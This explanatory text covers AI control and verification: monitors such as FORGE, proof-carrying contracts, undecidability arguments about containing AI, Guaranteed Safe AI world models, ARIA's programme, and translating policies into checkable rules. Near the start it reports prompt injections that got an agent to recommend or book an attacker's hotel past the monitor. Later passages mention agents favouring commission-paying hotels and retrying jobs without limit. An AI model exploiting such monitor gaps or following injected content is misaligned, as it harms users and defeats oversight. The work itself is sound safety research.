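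The attack succeeded in ten of the 4,745 attacked runs in the bottom row. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer to the user, which involves no tool call, so FORGE had nothing to intercept. When the software didn't repeat the user's request, the argument policy also let through three bookings of a hotel the attacker had chosen. The user had set a price ceiling and asked for the highest rating, but no rule checked either, so the bookings were loopholes.

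The completion figures might be quite different with a newer model, or on tasks that rely less on outside text. On a customer-service benchmark with three newer models, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. Success on that benchmark depends partly on following the company's rules, so blocking a forbidden cancellation can allow a task to succeed when it would otherwise have failed. The monitor itself took less than a millisecond per decision, but the mean time per run on AgentDojo rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds with the argument policy.

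### Checking a whole plan

FORGE checks each action when the agent attempts it, so it can take into account what the agent has already done but not what it will do next. Suppose the charity limits the total cost of a trip to $1,000, and the agent buys a $600 flight and then tries to book a $450 hotel. The monitor correctly blocks the hotel booking, but the charity has already paid for the flight and the traveller has nowhere to stay.

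If the agent submits its plan before acting, the controller can check all of it at once. When the plan says only that the flight will cost at most $600 and the hotel at most $450, the controller can ask a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, whether there are prices f and h such that

0 ≤ f ≤ 600, 0 ≤ h ≤ 450 and f + h > 1000.

The solver returns f = 600 and h = 450, for a total of $1,050. This counterexample is a reason to reject the plan, and the agent can use it to look for a cheaper hotel before buying anything. If the solver had found that no such prices exist, the plan would have been safe at every price within its limits. The drawback is that the whole-plan check can reject a plan because of prices that never occur. If the actual prices had been $520 and $400, a monitor that acts on real prices would have allowed both bookings.

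Plans with branches and retries need a *model checker*. Given a description of the possible states and the moves between them, it checks whether any path violates a restriction written in temporal logic. Suppose a plan says "pay the airline, and if no confirmation arrives, pay again", and a restriction says that the charity must never pay twice for one ticket. The model checker would find the path where the first payment succeeds, the confirmation gets lost and the agent pays again. A test run in which every confirmation arrived would miss this.

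### Suggestions that come with a proof

In these arrangements the controller does all the work of finding out whether a suggestion is safe. *Proof-carrying code* shifts most of that work to the supplier. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the idea to the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. The kernel publishes a safety policy and accepts a program from an unknown source only if the program comes with a valid proof that it follows the policy.

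*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the method. The recipient's software reads the program and computes a *verification condition*, a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the program complies with the policy. The supplier must prove this formula. The recipient then checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of the logic, and that the proof establishes the formula computed from this program. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the check still passes, the program still complies with the policy.

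Loops show how a finite proof can cover endlessly many runs. Suppose an agent writes a program that goes through a list of trips and books each one only if the total stays within $5,000. Let s be the amount spent so far. The supplier states an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start of every pass through the loop, in this case s ≤ 5000. The verification condition then has two parts:

- At the start, 0 ≤ 5000.
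- If s ≤ 5000 and the program books a trip only when s + fare ≤ 5000, then the new total is also at most 5000.

Both are easy to prove, and together they cover lists of any length. Necula's example has the same structure. It is a short assembly-language program that adds up the numbers in a list, with a proof that it reads only memory it is allowed to read.

Once a program has passed, the recipient can run it any number of times without checking it again. The recipient has to trust only its policy and the proof checker, which can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system whose trusted part, including the logic and the safety condition, is under 2,700 lines of code.

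Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, adapt the method to AI agents by requiring a proof for every tool call. Their example is close to the charity's. A family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires a rating of at least 7 for every hotel. In the notation of the previous section, with x for the records of the task, the contract requires at every moment that

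x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ every booked hotel has x.rating ≥ 7

where ⊆ means that everyone who has received the passport is on the list.

A program called the Airlock stands between the agent and its tools. For each call, it works out the statement the agent must prove, namely that the contract will still hold whatever the tool returns. In the example session, the agent first tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission. Nobody has rated the hotel, so the required statement is false and no proof exists. The agent has the hotel rated and gets a 5, which still doesn't make a proof possible. It then finds a different hotel, rated 8, and proves that a €900 booking stays within the contract, so the Airlock makes the booking. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest to reach any of these verdicts.

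A monitor like FORGE has to compute its own verdict, so its rules must be simple enough to evaluate on the spot. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, a clause for the Airlock can be any precise statement, because the agent has to find the proof. The contract also lets the agent divide its budget freely, with no separate limit on each payment. No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties agree on a language model with a fixed prompt and treat its rating as the truth. The agent proves only that the recorded rating is at least 7, so the hotel may still be unpleasant.

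*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes replacing the proof with a short cryptographic certificate. The verifier can check that an action meets the agreed condition without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all the private data behind it.

### What a program can decide

How far these checks can go depends on the queries the controller runs. Datalog queries can be evaluated efficiently because, for a fixed set of rules, evaluation time grows as a polynomial in the number of facts. For example, R2 mentions two events, x and y, so with n events there are at most n² pairs to try in each round. Each round either adds a new fact or ends the computation, and R1 and R2 can mark at most n events as tainted. A session with 1,000 events has at most a million pairs per round, and real engines avoid most of the repetition. The exponent depends on the rules,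 so the polynomial bound assumes that the policy stays the same as facts accumulate. The bound also doesn't cover outside functions, such as classifiers, which FORGE lets a rule call.

Model checking is harder. Großmann cites the classic result that checking formulas of linear temporal logic (the kind with G and F) is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and no known method solves one in polynomial time. The standard algorithms take time exponential in the length of the formula, but only proportional to the number of states in the model. Restrictions tend to be short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger obstacle. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give 2³⁰ states, over a billion.

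By *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the standard argument to harm. Suppose a test could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Given any program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so the test would reveal whether T ever finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

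Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that a property such as having a description of at most 100 states remains decidable. The charity's three restrictions on an itinerary are also decidable, since checking them takes two comparisons and a list lookup. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the suggestion is itself a program, or when the controller is used to certify the proposer as well as its suggestions.

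### Arguments from impossibility

Several authors conclude from such results that nobody can verify or contain a sufficiently capable AI system. Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a superintelligence as stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. They assume the superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Since the test for harm can't exist, the containment procedure can't exist either.

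*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more vivid version of the proof. For any program meant to verify whether an AI system is aligned, the paper constructs a system that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is technically decidable for them. But a single megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and checking them all would need a far bigger machine, which would also be unverified.

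Gumbau Mezquita adds that a verifier can't be *sound* (it never certifies an unsafe system), *complete* (it certifies every safe one) and *tractable* (it finishes in a reasonable time) all at once. He extends this to systems that rewrite themselves, for which no algorithm can determine in general whether a certified property will still hold after the next change.

Tolerating some error might not make safety easier to verify. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete even then. In a problem of this type, a single bad input is quick proof that the system is unsafe, but in general there is no known short proof that no bad input exists. Yao sees three remaining options, which are to limit capability, accept some risk that nobody can verify, or invent methods that don't rely on verification. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Yao was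 still working on a machine-checked version of the main theorems. Its broader claim that safe AI is a logical contradiction goes well beyond the complexity result.

Großmann uses results like these to argue that alignment isn't solvable in general. He acknowledges that they describe worst cases and don't rule out restricted systems that are easy to verify. But he still considers the worst case the right standard for claims of a general guarantee, since such a guarantee must cover rare and difficult cases.

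The theorems seem sound, but most of them require an exact test. Alfonseca and colleagues' containment procedure, for example, must let every harmless program run, so it must avoid over-restriction as well as loopholes. If over-restriction is allowed, the impossibility disappears, at least in its literal form, because a controller that rejects everything lets no harm through. The practical question is how much useful work a controller can accept if its only errors are over-restrictions.

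### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

The answer to these arguments is for the controller to accept only suggestions in a form it can check. It then has to decide only whether it has a valid proof that a suggestion is safe, rather than whether the suggestion itself is safe. It rejects any suggestion without a valid proof, whether the suggestion is known to be unsafe or its safety is unknown.

Melo and colleagues propose something close to this. They would build AI systems from components with proven properties and force them to stop after a fixed number of steps, because an agent that works in a loop might otherwise never produce anything to judge. A judge function would then examine every output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless substitute approved in advance. They accept that the judge takes time to run and that the substitutes make the system less accurate.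 They consider the judge itself the main practical difficulty, since someone has to define what it should approve.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check on one finite machine doesn't carry over once the machine modifies itself. This is a good objection to certifying the proposer once and then trusting it, but a much weaker one to a controller that checks every suggestion. If the charity's booking agent rewrote itself, its later suggestions would still have to satisfy the same three restrictions. The objection is strong again if the controller accepts a program that can rewrite itself while running.

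The controller will reject some safe suggestions because it cannot prove that they comply with the restrictions. Consider a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and books an uninsured flight if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. If it is true, the program never books anything and complies with every restriction. But mathematicians have been unable to prove the conjecture since 1742, so the controller has to reject the program.

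Ordinary suggestions can have a milder form of the same problem. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an agent working under proof-carrying code can't carry out legitimate actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity. If Yao's theorem is right, some safe systems have no short proof of their safety in any proof system that a computer can check quickly, however hard anyone looks for one. The theorem assumes that two complexity classes are different, as most computer scientists believe.

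How much the restrictions limit the system depends heavily on what the proposer suggests. They lose nothing when it suggests a booking at a stated price, because the check is trivial. The check also doesn't depend on how the proposer arrived at the booking, so the proposer can be as complex as the deployer likes. This partly answers Alfonseca and colleagues, who argue that restricted programs are useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. A system might use unrestricted computation to find a vaccine schedule that a simple program can check against a list of requirements. But if it suggests new software to run a power grid, someone has to restrict the software itself or prove things about it, and their objection is then stronger.

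Ciliberto and colleagues expect AI systems and automated provers to find the proofs, and they argue that AI is removing the labor of writing formal proofs by hand. An agent that can't find a proof may still waste time searching for one or settle for a worse action that is easier to justify. The controller could refer unproved suggestions to a person, but if there were many, that person would probably start approving them reflexively, as Anthropic observed among users of its coding agent.

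A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. In the travel contract, the proof that spending stays below €2,000 relies on a description of the booking tool in which the stated amount caps all charges, including fees. If the hotel still adds a charge at the front desk, the family could pay more than €2,000 even though every proof was valid.

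## Predicting what a suggestion would do

The proof in the travel contract relied on a description of how the booking tool behaves. This is a small *world model*, which predicts how the environment will respond to a suggestion. Checking a fare or a departure time requires no prediction, because both appear on the itinerary. But a restriction like "no patient is harmed" concerns what happens after the suggestion takes effect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs lead to.

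Suppose the charity also runs a rural clinic, where a battery that holds 100 units of energy powers a vaccine fridge overnight. If the battery runs out, the vaccines spoil and may not protect the patients who receive them. Each evening an AI system suggests which equipment to leave on, and a restriction limits the night's consumption to 100 units. The suggestion lists only devices, so the controller has to predict how much energy they will use.

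Let M(s) be the set of outcomes that the world model considers possible after suggestion s, and let R be the set of outcomes that satisfy the restriction. The controller accepts s if

M(s) ⊆ R

which means that every outcome the model considers possible satisfies the restriction. This makes the verdict conditional: if the real outcome is in M(s), the restriction holds. A proof can establish that M(s) lies inside R, since both are mathematical objects. Whether the real outcome lies inside M(s) depends on the fridge, the staff and the weather, and no proof about the model can settle that.

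### When the model is unsure

One evening the AI system suggests running the fridge, the fans and the lights. The world model predicts 40 to 50 units for the fridge, 25 to 35 for the fans and 15 to 25 for the lights, for a total of 80 to 110. Since 110 is over the limit, the controller rejects the plan. If the clinic would have used only 95 units, the rejection is an over-restriction.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the restriction and, where feasible, to overestimate them. If the predicted range is too wide, the controller will reject some safe plans, but if it is too narrow, the guarantee may be false. For example, if nobody had recorded the clinic's consumption on a hot night, the model might predict only 80 to 98 units. The controller would then accept the plan with a valid proof, and the battery could still run out.

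A restriction can also limit the probability of a bad outcome. If the three devices vary independently and every value in each range is equally likely, the chance of using more than 100 units is one in six. But the fridge and the fans both use more power on hot nights, so they don't vary independently, and the risk on a hot night could be much higher. The ranges alone aren't enough to calculate the probability. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to handle both *Bayesian* uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and *Knightian* uncertainty, which doesn't.

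They suggest treating human behaviour in the second way, because a model of people that is both accurate and easy to inspect may be impossible. A model can instead include a set of things people might do, and the restriction must then hold for each of them. The range for the lights, for example, covers nurses who go to bed early and nurses who read all night, without predicting which will happen.

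The clinic can get a plan accepted by improving the model or by changing the plan. If measurements narrow the fridge's range to 40–44 units and the fans' to 25–30, the worst case falls to 44 + 30 + 25 = 99. Alternatively, without learning more about the nurses' habits, the clinic could add a cut-off that limits the lights to 15 units. The worst case would then be 50 + 35 + 15 = 100, which is within the limit.

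### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of approaches with three parts *Guaranteed Safe AI*. The *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, so it corresponds to the corpus, and it ideally reflects a collective decision about how much risk to accept. The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system, or a single output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model, even if the system remains a black box.

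The guarantee can be a proof that nothing will go wrong, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. Ordinary testing doesn't qualify, because it only shows how the system behaved on the inputs somebody tried.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
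|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the software contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people wrote |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
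| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The clinic's ranges would be at about level 3 if an engineer had checked them. The charity's limit on the stated fare is closer to level 5, because the number on the itinerary is at most 600 whatever happens later. One system can mix levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to carry doubts about the model into the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a proof shows that a plan satisfies the restriction in the model. The plan should then satisfy it in reality with probability at least

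(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the clinic's model has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any night, the guarantee is about 97% for thirty nights but 69% for a year. The proof does not establish this bound, ε, which has to come from experience with the clinic. An estimate from ordinary nights may be too low if the proposer searches through unusual plans for one that the model allows.

### The argument for provable compliance

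In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of highly capable AI. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. As with proof-carrying code, people would need to trust only a small proof checker, not the AI that supplies the proof.

Finding the proofs is harder, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over this work. They noted that an AI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, a large collection of machine-checked mathematics, in 2020 and another proved 82.6% in 2022. They would have humans write the specifications, with AI assistance.

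They want to extend the method from software to physical devices, which would check for a proof of compliance before acting. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus. The design software would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, the DNA synthesis machine wouldn't run without a proof of safety, and the drones carrying the virus wouldn't take off without one.

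Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful systems of this kind to be ordinary code with a proof, not neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. AI would discover an algorithm, and other tools would turn it into the code and proof. In a toy example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool examined a black box that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm inside. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training set.

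Proving that a DNA design is safe for humans requires a model of human bodies, whereas addition requires no world model. Tegmark and Omohundro say that physical, digital and social systems can be precisely modelled as formal systems. Their argument depends heavily on this claim, but they support it much less thoroughly than their claims about proofs.

### Dalrymple's plan for building the models

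Dalrymple set out to supply these models through a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) calls the controller a *gatekeeper*. AI systems would help experts describe the relevant part of the world, and the restrictions on it, in a language that both people and proof checkers can read. Teams of people would then audit the model, because every later proof depends on it. Other AI systems would search for proofs and train a task-specific system that the gatekeeper can verify.

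The language would have to let models from different fields work together. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a model of the power grid. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the specification limits the probability that the AI system injures someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. Checking this limit requires the model to predict two futures, one with the system's action and one without it.

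Dalrymple also plans for the possibility that the model is wrong. While the system runs, software would compare incoming measurements with the model's assumptions, and a more cautious backup would be ready to take over if verification failed. If the clinic's battery had lost 70 units by 2 a.m. and the model allowed for at most 60, the condition behind that night's guarantee would no longer hold. The backup could then switch off everything except the fridge. This works when damage builds up slowly enough to interrupt, but it wouldn't help if the prediction was about an injection that a nurse had already given.

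For early demonstrations, Dalrymple looked for problems where scientists broadly agree on how things work, good measurements are available, and small differences in starting conditions don't make the predictions unreliable. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials. He hoped to show that, in at least one narrow field, an AI system with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing operations.

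### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no engineered system today has a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't cause a failure. The guarantee didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Mars missions have historically failed about half the time, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

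Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A perfect simulation would also need the body's initial state. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the microbiology needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress.

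Predicting the effects of words may be even harder. A chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so Dickson asks whose mind the model should include. He also doubts that expert-level AI would solve these problems quickly, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on them. Even a correct proof about a DNA machine wouldn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

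One commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dalrymple and colleagues propose something less ambitious than what he was attacking, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, without simulating anybody's body. This is a good reply, but it replaces "harms nobody" with "does not match the list", so a new pathogen might pass. Dickson also had some reason to address the stronger claim, because he quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues propose keeping the risk from harmful uses of DNA synthesis below a conservative bound.

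In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. Engineers can restrict themselves to building systems designed for proof, just as a controller can be limited to accepting suggestions it can check. The cut-off on the clinic's lights is a simple example of such a system. Omohundro added that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces at work in everyday life, and that engineers have formal models for their own fields.

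Another commenter thought designing for proof would work for a system's own behaviour but not for its effects on everything else. A programmer could prove that a robot never runs two motors in opposite directions, but would find it much harder to prove that a program's apparently innocent requests won't trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. The second proof would need a model of every system the program might affect. This objection seems to deserve more weight than the dispute over physics, because the problem arises even in software, the easiest environment to model.

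The commenters also disagreed about how much knowing the laws of physics helps. One argued that someone who knew only the basic theory, and had never seen water freeze, couldn't predict how it freezes under pressure. Engineers' models rely on measurements at each level, and builders add large safety margins for what the models miss. Another defended the theory's completeness but said he probably agreed about formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

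One of their three replies to the objection that the world is too complex is that the model can include its own uncertainty. This keeps the guarantee from claiming more than is known, but for a poorly understood subject the range of possible outcomes may be so wide that the controller rejects almost every suggestion.

They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. A system can correct its plan as it goes, without predicting everything in advance, and it can accidentally cause harm that neither it nor anyone else predicted. Even if the system had an accurate model, people might be unable to extract or audit it.

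Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests. Writing assumptions down is useful because the clinic's staff can dispute a range of 25 to 35 units for the fans more easily than an AI system's unexplained judgment that the plan is safe. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof based on it adds little if nobody knows how likely the assumption is to be false.

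### What changed at ARIA by 2026

ARIA backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine application teams. One planned to develop safety specifications, test problems and software for AI systems that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. The industry had not adopted such systems because they lacked safety guarantees. The other team planned to use probabilistic models to verify AI systems for business processes.

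A third team worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It was still building and testing solutions with industrial partners, and ARIA does not report a supply chain running under a safety guarantee.

The programme then changed direction. In 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award that it had intended to give to a single organisation for the machine-learning work. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI was improving faster than he had expected, so many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway.

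ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications that combine software with physical systems. The existing teams could finish their first phase, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few of them. The programme had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, partly in the hope that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA concluded that events had disproved that hypothesis, and gave this as a further reason for dropping the second phase.

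Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models and proofs. She also considers early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for three to six teams to build security software backed by machine-checked proofs.

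The new focus has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The work needed to prove such software correct has usually grown too fast as systems get larger, but Ammann expects AI to change that. One candidate Dalrymple mentioned is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

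ARIA attributes the new direction to the pace of AI, not to a failure to model the physical world. But the programme has moved towards the kind of problem where Dickson also expects formal verification to be useful. Ammann suggests that for climate, epidemics and the economy, verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic can still make wrong predictions, so verifying consistency would not guarantee that a suggested policy is safe.

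Dalrymple has become more pessimistic about timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports his view that the science needed to assure the reliability of advanced AI probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thinks the next best option is to control and limit the damage.

Cybersecurity still requires a world model, though usually a smaller one. It has to describe the inputs the software can receive and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about the software alone wouldn't have covered those attacks.

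## Translating intent into restrictions

A proof that a plan satisfies a restriction is only useful if the restriction expresses what the deployer wanted. Most deployers start with a sentence in a staff handbook or an unwritten wish, and somebody has to translate it into a rule that a program can check. The translator draws out what the deployer wants, splits it into single clauses, chooses predicates, ties the predicates to data the controller can observe, writes the rule, and settles the exceptions and the default. Each step can lose part of the intent, and the loss carries into the steps that follow.

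### What each step can lose

When a translator asks what the deployer wants, some answers will have two readings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A colleague would ask which the user meant, or would know from the context. A language model picks a reading based on patterns in its training data, which contain no information about this particular user.

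Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder that asks the user such questions. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their results differ, and asks whether a proposed result is right. This works well for ambiguity, but it can't reveal a wish that is missing from all the candidates. If no candidate travel policy mentions sleep, TiCoder will never ask the charity about sleep.

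*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an omission of this kind found in practice. The VIGIL system monitors agents that use *skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools from third parties, and translates the rules in each skill's documentation. NVIDIA's instructions for running jobs on a shared computing cluster set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs. NVIDIA acknowledged that this was a real cost concern.

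Splitting a policy into clauses can lose a qualifier. One skill's documentation restricted bulk calendar changes. The translated rule omitted "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

When choosing predicates, the translator often replaces the deployer's wish with something that usually accompanies it. No booking system has a field for "fit to work", so the translator might use a short layover instead. Such substitutions introduce the double misfit that Schauer described into a corpus, because the restriction then forbids some suggestions that satisfy the wish and permits some that don't.

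Even a clear predicate needs a source of data. *ActPlane* examined 1,127 instructions to coding agents that concern things a computer can observe, such as commands and file changes. For 73.6% of them, the text alone was not enough to write a rule. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. The project's files usually contain the missing information, but 9.4% of the instructions depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved a change.

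Some facts never reach the controller. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required in between. VIGIL missed the violation because it could detect that the script ran but not what the script did.

Writing the rule means filling in details that the English leaves out. For one project in the programming language Go, ActPlane's rule blocks the agent's commit unless the test command has finished successfully since the last change to a source file. The English instruction, "Run tests before committing", doesn't specify that the tests must pass or that they must run after the last change. Without those conditions, an agent could commit after a failed test, or run the tests, edit the code and then commit.

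One wrong connective can also make a rule far too weak. Lahiri discusses GPT-4's specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also needed to require that every shared element appear in the result.

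People tend to leave out exceptions because they state a rule for the ordinary case and think of an exception only when one arises. The charity would excuse a medical evacuation from its ban on early departures, but a translator working from the handbook alone would not know that. Whether a missing clause causes a loophole or an over-restriction depends partly on the corpus's default.

### Three translations of "fit to work"

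Suppose the charity's travel desk notices that the corpus doesn't cover its wish for staff to arrive fit to work. It considers three restrictions:

- **Layover limit:** no layover may exceed 6 hours.
- **Travel time limit:** the journey may take at most 16 hours from first departure to final arrival.
- **Sleep rule:** the traveller must have at least 7 hours in a booked room on the night before the first meeting.

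The travel desk tries them on six itineraries, all of which satisfy the original corpus:

| Itinerary | Would the charity accept it? | Layover limit | Travel time limit | Sleep rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $420 trip, 14-hour overnight layover in the terminal, 21 hours in total | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The same flights with an airport hotel room | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Four 2-hour flights with 5-hour layovers, 23 hours in total, arriving on the morning of the meeting | No | Accept | Reject | Reject |
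| Direct 7-hour flight landing at 06:00, meeting at 09:00 | No | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 1-hour flight on the morning of the meeting, after a night at home | Yes | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 9-hour day flight across eight time zones to the east, hotel by midnight, meeting at 09:00 | No | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The layover limit handles the case that prompted it but restricts only the time between flights. It allows a sleepless night on a plane and a whole day of five-hour waits. It also rules out a long layover at the airport hotel, where the traveller could sleep.

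The travel time limit excludes the four-flight journey because it counts the total time. But it counts an hour in bed the same as an hour on a terminal bench, and it still allows the short overnight flight. It would also exclude every journey from London to Sydney, since all routes take longer than 16 hours.

The sleep rule is closest to the wish. It also handles travellers who have a free day before their meeting, because it applies only to the last night. However, the controller needs more data to apply it, because the itinerary doesn't show when the meeting starts or whether the traveller has a room. Since the rule relies on hotel bookings, it rejects travellers who slept at home.

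It also checks only whether the traveller has a chance to sleep, because nobody can observe the sleep before approving the ticket. The last itinerary satisfies all three restrictions, but the traveller reaches the hotel at midnight local time, when it is four in the afternoon at home, and the meeting starts at one in the morning home time.

Requiring all three would be worse, because it would rule out both acceptable itineraries and still allow the eastward one. The travel desk would do better to keep the sleep rule, count a night at home as a night in a booked room, and add a condition about time zones. Even then, it would be relying on its ability to think of examples, and it might not think of a traveller with flu.

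### A car's window policy, from sentence to commands

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, carry out a complete translation for an AI assistant in a car. When the assistant turns on the air conditioning, the car's policy requires it to close all windows "if they are open more than 20%".

A language model splits the policy into rules that each have one condition and one remedy. It gives this rule the number 011, classes it as an action the assistant must take on its own initiative, and records the command that triggers it, which is the one that turns on the air conditioning. A second pass turns the rule into something a program can execute. In slightly simplified notation:

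```
read:     get_vehicle_window_positions
fields:   window_*_position
test:     > 20
command:  open_close_window(<matching window>, 0)
```

The asterisk stands for any window's name. The program reads the positions, tests each one, and writes a command for every window that passes.

Suppose the driver's window is open 25%, the passenger's 100%, and the two rear windows 0% and 10%. Only 25 and 100 are greater than 20, so the program produces exactly two commands:

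```
open_close_window(DRIVER, 0)
open_close_window(PASSENGER, 0)
```

If the assistant proposes only turning on the air conditioning, the controller returns the proposal with these two commands and the readings that led to them. When the assistant adds the commands, the controller simulates their effect, finds no window open more than 20%, and approves the new version. The simulation also catches proposals that would themselves cause a violation, such as opening every window to 50% while turning on the air conditioning.

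The rule depends on current data, so another check blocks the air-conditioning command until the assistant has read the window positions. This is a good way to connect predicates to data, because the rule can't silently pass when the data is missing.

The English sentence could also mean that if any window is open more than 20%, all of them must close. The rear window at 10% would then have to close too, and the correct answer would be three commands. The 20% threshold suggests that the manufacturer tolerates small gaps, although closing every window would help the air conditioning. The compiled rule consistently applies the window-by-window reading and doesn't record the other one.

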